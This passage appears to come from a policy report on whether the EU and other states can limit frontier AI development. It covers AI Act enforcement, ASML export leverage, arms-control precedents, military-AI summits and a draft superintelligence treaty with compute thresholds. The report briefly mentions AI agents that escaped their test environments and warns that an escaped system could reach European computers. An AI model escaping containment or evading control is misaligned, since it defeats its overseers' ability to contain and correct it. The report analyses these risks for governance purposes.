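**Market size.** The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy people, so leaving its market would be expensive for any company that sells AI subscriptions or business software. Market size gives the EU less power over a company that makes little money from its models, or that expects a new model to earn far more than European customers could pay.

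**Enforcement capacity.** The AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office can investigate and fine a developer centrally, which is an advantage over the EU's privacy regulators, whose work is split among 27 countries.

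The EU's AI Act is stricter than US federal law, which has no comparable duties for frontier developers. California's law is clearer on internal use, however, so a company that wanted a single worldwide policy might follow California on that point. The EU has no rule on the size of training runs, so companies have none to copy.

An EU rule on AI sales to Europeans is hard to escape because the customers will not leave the EU to get better AI. A rule on training is easier to escape because companies already do nearly all of their training outside the EU and could move the rest.

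Frontier AI is partly divisible, meaning that companies can confine some of the changes EU rules require to Europe, while others are likely to reach other markets too. Companies have good reason to train one model for the whole world, since training a separate European model could nearly double the cost. If Europe required a change in the training data, a company that wanted to sell there might therefore make the change for everyone. Safety work is also hard to confine to one region. Better security at a data centre protects the model for every customer, and anyone in the world can read the public summary of the model's training content.

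Companies can vary a model's release by region much more easily than its training. A company can block European users or exclude Europe from the model's licence, and train the same model either way. Apple made a similar split in its software in 2024, when it allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU because European law required it, but kept its own rules in most other places. AI companies can also delay a European release. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to people in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator.

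The clearest example for AI models came in 2024, when Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from developers based in the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta still trained those models and released them elsewhere, so the EU affected who could use them but not what Meta built.

Italy's privacy regulator may have prompted a worldwide change when it blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, with an age check and a way for Europeans to object to its use of their data. The same week, it let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI's technology chief denied that the ban was the reason, and the change affected what data the company collected rather than how capable a model it could build. The AI Act is not publicly known to have made any developer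 stop a training run or change a frontier model worldwide.

### Can the Act restrict development?

The Act directly restricts the sale and use of AI in Europe. It affects development elsewhere only if the developer wants to sell in Europe. How much a company would give up to do so depends on how much the European market is worth to it. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €40 billion a year, including €8 billion in the EU. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or 15% of its annual European sales. The company would do better to comply if the Commission demanded tests and paperwork costing €100 million, but it would do better to leave Europe than to abandon a model expected to add €12 billion a year elsewhere.

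The Commission's power is therefore greatest when companies lose little by complying. It can probably obtain documents, evaluations, incident reports and better security from the main American developers. It could also delay a release in Europe, and the delay might spread to other regions if the company preferred to launch everywhere on the same day. It can't make a company stop training a model that is not meant for Europeans. It also couldn't easily impose a general halt through its Article 93 power to reduce risks, because that power depends on an evaluation of a particular model that the Act already covers.

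The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a ban, from 2 December, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, Help Net Security reports. The EU could ban superintelligence in the same way, or extend the Act to models that companies use only internally. Neither change would bind a laboratory in Texas or Shenzhen that had no business in Europe. Keeping a product out of Europe would protect most Europeans from many harms, such as deceptive chatbots. It would do little against loss of control, because a system that escaped could reach European computers even if it had never been for sale there.

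## Does building little frontier AI weaken the EU's case for limits?

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up its main idea before the European Parliament. She said the heads of the most advanced AI companies wanted to slow work on self-improving models and "pace the frontier", and argued that politicians should be as clear about this as the developers, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Reuters described this as support for a pause, but she spoke only of slowing and pacing.

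In the same speech, her annual State of the Union address, she said that Europeans did not have to develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. An opponent of limits could conclude from her two statements that Europe wants others to give up technology it doesn't have.

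Von der Leyen's proposals were modest. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she would invite the main frontier laboratories to a discussion to support "ongoing industry efforts". The companies would therefore still decide how much to slow down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she set no date for the meeting. She also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning. She still wanted Europe to develop AI, saying that it needed more computing power and its own capabilities for national security.

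Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a mixed response in the European Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. The experts whom Soares and Jahangir interviewed raised other objections. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found von der Leyen unusually direct about the dangers but thought clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems were missing. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected that Amodei's rhetoric had been "copied almost wholesale". Both experts' criticisms would apply equally if Europe had the world's best AI laboratories.

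### What cheap restraint tells other governments

A government that accepts a limit shows that it values the limit more than what it gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under a lasting limit the EU would lose 1 unit of future income and security and the United States would lose 20. The EU's acceptance would then show only that it values the limit at more than 1 unit, as even a mildly worried government might, while American acceptance would show a value above 20. The EU's actual loss would very likely be smaller too, because it has so much less AI compute than the United States.

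This makes a European endorsement of limits weak evidence of how worried European leaders are, but it has no bearing on whether they are right to worry. The agents that escaped from their test environments belonged to American companies, and anyone can judge those incidents whatever Europe would lose from a slowdown.

Having few laboratories is a practical handicap for the EU in a negotiation, because it has little to offer. The United States and China could each offer to slow down if the other did. If every data centre in the EU stopped training, more than 95% of the world's AI compute would be unaffected, so neither power would concede much in return.

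Europe would still give something up under international limits. Mistral's latest valuation exceeds €21 billion, and a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is training a frontier model meant to support all the EU's official languages, according to *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that retells a Politico report. European businesses would also have to do without better imported models.

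Guancha describes an open disagreement among European executives over whether to stay in the frontier race. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that if Europe only built applications on foreign models, it would get what others left over and run up a serious trade imbalance. Jarek Kutylowski, who heads the German translation company DeepL, said that companies now spend on AI models some of what they used to spend on software engineers' pay, and that without European models part of that value would go to the United States. Max Junestrand of Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to lawyers, thought it very unrealistic to set up a competitive frontier laboratory now. Each man's view suits his business, since Mensch and Kutylowski sell their own models and Junestrand sells an application. But the disagreement shows that the EU has a constituency that would lose from a limit,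 even if it is small by American standards.

### The June cut-off

In June 2026 the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them for nearly three weeks. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that the order, widely known as the "kill switch", particularly alarmed European governments. It also reports that 70% to 80% of Europeans use American models. In August the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned a meeting of French employers that whoever controls the most powerful models could cut Europe off "in order to coerce or punish us".

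The Commission gained its own power to order a model off the European market that same month. Europe's dependence on American models makes this power awkward to use, because a ban would also hurt the European companies that had built the model into their work. These companies could replace one American model with another, with Mistral's or with a Chinese open-weight model, but they could not easily replace all the American models at once. The Commission can therefore credibly threaten a single developer but hardly the whole American industry. Washington might also respond to a ban by withholding other models.

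Testing also depends on American consent. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad. An anonymous European official thought this could happen again. The EU can hardly offer to verify other countries' compliance if it must wait months to examine a model it already regulates.

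The cut-off does support one part of the European argument, because it showed that a government can make a leading developer switch off its best models. It also gave Europeans a selfish reason to want international rules. A treaty restricting the most dangerous systems could guarantee members access to the permitted ones, which no contract with an American company can guarantee while Washington is free to intervene.

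### American pressure and the delayed rules

The United States has publicly pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, and the EU has loosened some of them. It is harder to establish whether the pressure caused the changes.

The main change is the digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend several digital laws. Its AI part, which the EU adopted in 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. The delay is 16 months for uses such as software that screens job applicants, and a year for AI inside products such as medical devices.

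| American pressure | European decision | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Vice President Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation" of AI, and Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules | The Commission announced that it would withdraw a draft law on liability for AI | Same month, but the Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the draft |
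| April 2025: the US mission in Brussels objected to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models | The Commission published the Code in July | The Commission went ahead |
| 24 November 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in digital rules | The Commission had proposed the omnibus on 19 November | The proposal came first, though earlier threats may have influenced it |
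| December 2025: the US trade representative's office threatened European service companies, including Mistral | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026 | No delay |

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late too. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, pointed to companies more than to the White House when he told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook".

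The omnibus left the dates unchanged for the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties fall mainly on American companies, so Washington would probably have started with them if it had dictated the omnibus. American threats may have made a delay more attractive to the Commission, but nobody has shown that they were decisive.

The postponed rules govern uses of AI, so the delay hardly affects the EU's power over frontier developers. It may do more harm to the EU's reputation. A government that puts off its own rules when companies complain will find it harder to convince Beijing that it would keep to a limit for decades.

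According to Boursorama, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main architects, want stricter law. They regret that the EU gave up on making AI providers liable for the damage they cause. They also object to the Act's exemption for research and testing, which they believe exposes Europeans to dangerous experiments. The Commission disputes this, as it has over the Hugging Face attack.

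### ASML's machines

Europe's strongest claim to a say over frontier AI comes from ASML, which makes circuit-printing machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. It is the only company that sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need to make the most advanced AI chips. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024.

An embargo on new ASML machines would work slowly. Suppose chipmakers already have 300 machines and buy 45 a year. If deliveries stopped, the number of machines would be unable to grow by 15% in the first year, but the existing 300 would keep printing chips. Chipmakers could also print fewer phone chips and more AI chips. The embargo would take effect faster if ASML also stopped sending spare parts and engineers.

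The EU can't order such an embargo on its own. It keeps a common list of goods that need an export licence, but member states issue the licences, so the decision would lie mainly with the Dutch government. The United States also has influence, because ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego and American export rules can cover foreign-made machines that contain American technology. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew a licence to sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

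The Netherlands has already used most of this leverage against China. It could offer to relax the controls in exchange for a limit, but only if Washington agreed. The Netherlands and the United States each have leverage over the other. If ASML stopped supplying TSMC, Nvidia would eventually run short of chips, but the American government could cut off ASML's supply of light sources and leave it unable to build anything. ASML is therefore much more useful for enforcing a limit that Washington accepts than for pressuring Washington to accept one.

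China could retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) put the EU's dependence on China at more than 80% for many critical raw materials and 90% for some rare earths, so Beijing could withhold those as well.

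ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the AI developer Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. If the Dutch government asked ASML to enforce a limit, it would be asking ASML to reduce the value of that stake as well as its own sales.

### A broker with a side

Building little frontier AI weakens the EU's bargaining position, but it could also make the EU a useful broker between the United States and China. Neither country needs to fear that a European laboratory will overtake its own during a slowdown, so the EU has less reason than either to design a limit that favours its own developers. The EU also sells to both countries and has experience writing technical rules for companies from around the world.

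The EU has filled such a role before without being neutral. Its foreign policy chiefs coordinated the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while the EU had an oil embargo on the country. But coordinating the talks gave the EU little power to keep governments in the agreement, and it could not hold the agreement together after the United States left in 2018.

The EU would find it hard to claim neutrality on AI after the September speech. Von der Leyen said that dangerous hacking models would soon be "in the hands of adversaries", and the partners she named, Canada and Britain, are American allies. She also complained that the EU's trade deficit with China had reached €1 billion a day and promised to use every available tool to reduce it. Chinese officials would see the EU as a trade rival and an ally of the United States, their main competitor.

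Pax Silica makes the problem worse. The United States launched this initiative in Washington in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, among trusted partners. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The EU attended the launch as a guest. The declaration is not binding and does not name China, but its aim of ending "coercive dependencies" is easy to read as a reference to dependence on Chinese minerals.

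A member of Pax Silica can still propose a limit on AI, host negotiations and publish test results. But it can't credibly present itself as neutral between the United States and China, because it has agreed to help the United States build an AI supply chain that relies less on China. Beijing objected when Amodei asked for pacing and chip controls together, and a European proposal from inside Pax Silica would invite the same objection. The Netherlands' position matters more than the Commission's, because the Dutch government decides, through licensing, where ASML's machines go.

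Pax Silica's purpose for now is to build more AI, but membership could also help a future limit. The countries that supply the chips, memory and machines would already be meeting, and they could do much of the enforcement if Washington ever wanted to restrict compute.

That leaves the EU a technical role, in which it could develop tests and inspection methods that other countries trusted because they could repeat them. The EU wouldn't have to be neutral to do this, but it would need people who understand frontier models. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, and that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware even if it doesn't try to win. Her point was about industrial advantage, but it applies to inspectors too. If Europe stopped training large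 models altogether, its inspectors might after some years no longer know what to look for in other developers' models.

### Would Europe still want limits if it caught up?

The EU is trying to build its own AI instead of relying on others. In late July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train advanced models. Guancha puts the whole plan at €30 billion, and The National puts the public funding at €10 billion. The National reports that the five largest American AI companies were expected to invest $450 billion in 2026 alone, about thirteen times the value of the entire European plan.

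Even so, the gigafactories would matter. The Commission has described one as a site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a single site could repeat the training of Grok 4 in

5 × 10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days, if it did nothing else. In practice many companies would share it. But a Europe with several such sites could train models well above the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and supporters of a limit would then need its compliance as well as its approval.

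At a news conference in Brussels on industrial AI, von der Leyen sounded much less content to let others lead than she had in her speech to the Parliament. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* quotes her as saying that Europe may be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here". She warned that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". Her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented proposals there whose ambitions for 2030 include raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%.

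That target is very ambitious. If the world's AI compute doubles every year for four years, it will grow 16-fold. If the EU starts at 5% of the total, it would have to increase its compute 48-fold (16 × 3) to reach 15% in that time. One researcher told Soares and Jahangir that the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's capacity. That would not raise the EU's share if the rest of the world also tripled its capacity.

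If the EU did reach 15%, it would have more reason to race. By the formula from the worked example of two rival states, again with a catastrophe's damage set at 90, a state that expects to gain 1 from racing will match its rival's restraint once the risk of catastrophe reaches 1.1%. If it expects to gain 10, the risk must reach 10%. European support for limits could therefore weaken as European laboratories improved, even if nobody in Brussels changed their mind about the danger.

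Lobbying by European AI companies has already helped turn some EU governments against binding rules. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's three largest economies, France, Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for the general models on which companies build AI products, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, then seven months old, and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. The final Act kept binding duties, but an industry with seven gigafactories would probably have more influence than these two companies did.

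Von der Leyen, however, plans for Europe to profit mainly from using AI. Help Net Security lists the sectors the Commission is concentrating on as health, transport, agrifood, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, where European companies have industrial data that could train specialised models. If most of the new computing capacity went to such models, Europe would lose little from a ban on superintelligence. If it went to general models meant to rival Claude and Gemini, the EU would probably still accept a fixed ceiling high enough for its companies to catch up, but it would have as much reason as China to refuse a freeze that kept everyone in their present positions.

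## What do earlier arms-control efforts show about states that stay out?

Arms-control treaties have often worked even when some relevant states did not join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century, although several countries refused to join and built nuclear weapons. Other efforts failed because rivals could not agree on who should disarm first, because a member cheated, or because the only states that joined had nothing to give up.

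### Who gives up an advantage first

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission, proposed that an international authority should control everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors could enter any country, and no state could veto punishment for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

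Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The United States insisted on inspecting Soviet laboratories before it disarmed, which the Soviet Union refused to allow while only the Americans had bombs. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

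Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945, so he might have refused any plan. But a gradual exchange would have asked for less trust. Suppose a state gains 10 if both sides carry out the whole deal and loses 30 if it gives up its advantage and its rival does not follow. If p is its confidence that the rival will follow, it will go first only if

10p ≥ 30(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 75%. If the two sides split the deal into ten equal steps and each stops when the other fails to match it, the most a state can lose is 3. It then needs only 3/13, or about 23%.

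The United States and China could trade limits on compute in this way, for instance by opening one data centre at a time to inspection. The sequence in Amodei's plan for pacing is closer to Baruch's, because the leading country would keep and even extend its advantage while it sought the other's agreement.

### An unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is openly unequal. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

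About 190 states accepted these terms. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own weapons.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it did not object to limits in principle. In the 1960s it asked for a treaty under which the nuclear powers would stop adding to their arsenals and other states would promise not to build any. It argued that the final text addressed the spread of weapons to new countries but ignored the growth of existing stockpiles. The treaty also permanently divided states into two classes according to when they had first tested a nuclear weapon. The privileged class included China, which had fought India in 1962 and tested a bomb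 in 1964. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed that all countries eliminate their nuclear weapons by 2010. Ten years later, after India had tested nuclear weapons itself, the government adviser Jaswant Singh called the existing order "nuclear apartheid".

The principle also suited India's wish to keep its options open, but it is still a good reason to expect India to prefer a single ceiling on AI over a freeze.

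India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pakistan would not join without India, and both now have nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow sales of civilian nuclear technology to India even though it was still outside the treaty. India therefore eventually got much of what members had received for agreeing not to build nuclear weapons.

China and France also stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first, but both joined in 1992. So if China refused an AI limit at first, it might still join later. But China joined the nuclear treaty after it had built an arsenal, and on terms that let it keep one. If it joined a ban on superintelligence only after building one, that would be too late.

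### A member that cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the same weapons for everyone, so it avoids India's objection. It has more than 185 members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, and within about two years of signing had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

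Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect. In the earlier example of two racing states, detection deterred cheating only if it came in time for the other side to respond, and the programme was discovered far too late for that.

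Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States had really stopped making germ weapons. It had in fact given them up in 1969, but without inspections it could not easily convince the Soviets. A state that signs an AI treaty and cheats is at least as worrying as China staying outside it, because a state that stays out gives the others warning.

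### A ban that no nuclear power joined

In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since. The treaty has been in force since 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but it has not eliminated any of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. An AI pause that covered only the European Union and a few dozen countries without frontier developers would likewise have almost no direct effect.

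Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons hope to make the weapons shameful over time, as campaigners did with landmines. Stigma can help, but fear of a state that stayed out can outweigh it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 landmine ban, which more than 160 states accepted. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

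### Military AI: three summits

The closest precedents for an AI treaty concern military uses of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on these uses in 2023, and each summit produced a non-binding document. The table draws mainly on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The figures for the latest summit also draw on *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, and on the list of endorsing states in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

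| Summit | States that endorsed the document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

Russia and India are not on the Spanish list of endorsers either, but three other nuclear-armed states are: Britain, France and Pakistan. The document's demands are limited. Dawn describes 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. RSIS notes that the document leaves out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions.

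Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, so rivalry with China does not explain the whole decline. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. He said Russia and China were moving very fast. An American or Chinese minister could have used the same argument to justify staying out.

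### Autonomous weapons: two more years of talks

Since 2014, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have repeatedly done so.

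Consensus among 128 states is very hard to reach. If each independently had a 1% chance of objecting, all would agree only about 28% of the time (0.99^128). Under the same assumption of independence, two states that each had a 10% chance of objecting would agree 81% of the time. Real objections are not independent, but the comparison is a reason to start an AI limit with the few states whose consent it most needs.

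Support for a treaty is overwhelming where decisions don't require consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution in favour of negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained. The US position seems to have hardened, since only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed a resolution in December 2024, though that resolution led only to informal talks.

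The convention's parties met in Geneva the following month. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda over the presence of observers, including the European Union. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within one year. Without a great power leading them, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting treaty negotiations.

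Early on 21 November the parties agreed on a two-year process. Government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" a text instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. States have therefore agreed to write rules on autonomous weapons but have not agreed to make them binding. Because the experts also need consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

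China was not the main obstacle to a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that retells a Guardian article, lists China and Iran among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. But China gives up little by being open to a protocol. In a 2022 paper, China suggested banning only weapons with a set of extreme features, including being impossible to switch off after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept that ban and keep building most autonomous drones. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told The Straits Times that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

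The same convention has produced one encouraging precedent. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council later accepted the ban. Great powers can therefore give up a weapon in advance. They gave up little in this case, however, because armies could still use lasers to aim other weapons. Giving up drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio link would be a greater sacrifice, because they are already valuable in Ukraine.

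### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

The United States and China have twice endorsed human control over military AI, once in writing and once, as far as is publicly known, only in conversation.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told journalists that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

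The sentence has no legal force, and neither government offered a way to check it. It covers the decision to launch but not, for example, an AI system that warns a president of incoming missiles. In 2025 both countries, like every other nuclear-armed state, opposed or abstained on a broader UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks, RSIS notes. Still, China agreed to the sentence in Lima only two months after refusing the Seoul document, so it may find a statement between two equals easier to accept than a text from a summit that others organised.

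The second case depends on an American official's account. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". By SI he meant AI in general. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

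The published Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention military decisions. China may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or he may have presented a general remark as a specific promise.

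Bessent's version is also ambiguous. Its first half covers every military decision but its second covers only "major" actions, and a human could count as "involved" after approving a list of targets without having time to read it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. American diplomats in Geneva cited the presidents' discussion of human control that same week, according to Antena 3, but still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

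### How well does the comparison with weapons hold?

Frontier AI has far more commercial value than a weapon, which makes agreement harder. A country that gives up nuclear bombs loses no revenue and can still have nuclear power, because most reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5% and bombs usually need about 90%. There is no accepted threshold like this between useful and dangerous AI. Even the nuclear threshold leaves less margin than those percentages suggest, because enriching uranium to 4% already takes about three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90%. A country with a large civilian programme has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. Countries that trained models up to an agreed limit would be similarly close to dangerous AI, so a treaty would need to set the limit low enough to leave some margin.

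Private ownership is a smaller obstacle. Companies own most frontier AI and can lobby against a treaty, whereas in 1946 the American government owned the country's atomic bombs and the plants that made them. But private American chemical companies supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. They had a commercial reason, since the convention's members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. AI companies would lose much more from a treaty than chemical companies lost from the convention, which left nearly all of the chemical companies' ordinary products unrestricted.

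AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which somebody has to make or smuggle. A trillion-parameter model that takes up one terabyte could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Copying is less of a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because there is no superintelligence to copy yet.

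A limit on AI training would be harder to check than a limit on missile silos, but probably easier than a ban on germ weapons, which need only a modest laboratory. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest nuclear tests. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing. Autonomous weapons are a poor guide to limits on training, because an army could remove the human operator from a drone with a software update. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that criminals and other private individuals can buy or build some of these weapons, which is not true of a frontier training run.

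An AI limit could be easier to agree on than most arms control because superintelligence may endanger whoever builds it. A bomb in storage threatens its owner only through accident or theft, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill its builders too. President Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviets, partly because his advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and had little military use. Leaders who thought the same of superintelligence might also choose not to build it, even without a treaty, but Trump and many others expect it to be enormously useful.

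A ban on superintelligence would be more vulnerable to hold-outs than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been. Other countries could tolerate India's refusal to join the treaty because the American and Soviet arsenals remained far larger than anything India could build. If a hold-out built a superintelligence, the members of a ban would have no stronger system to counter it.

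## Could a limit on AI development be checked without trust?

Countries that joined a ban on superintelligence would have to find any secret project before it succeeded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for this, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which campaigns for such a ban, and they concede that governments are not yet willing to sign one. They assume that the United States and China will distrust each other, so much of the treaty covers verification, or how members would check that the others comply.

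### The draft treaty of November 2025

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other members. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, after access to the code and data |
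| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ceiling is very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute to train as the ceiling allows, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Companies could keep running the models they already had, so American companies would keep the best ones. The Chinese government would surely notice that Chinese companies could not legally train models as good.

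Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could not sell AI chips to non-members without special permission.

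The draft also restricts the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

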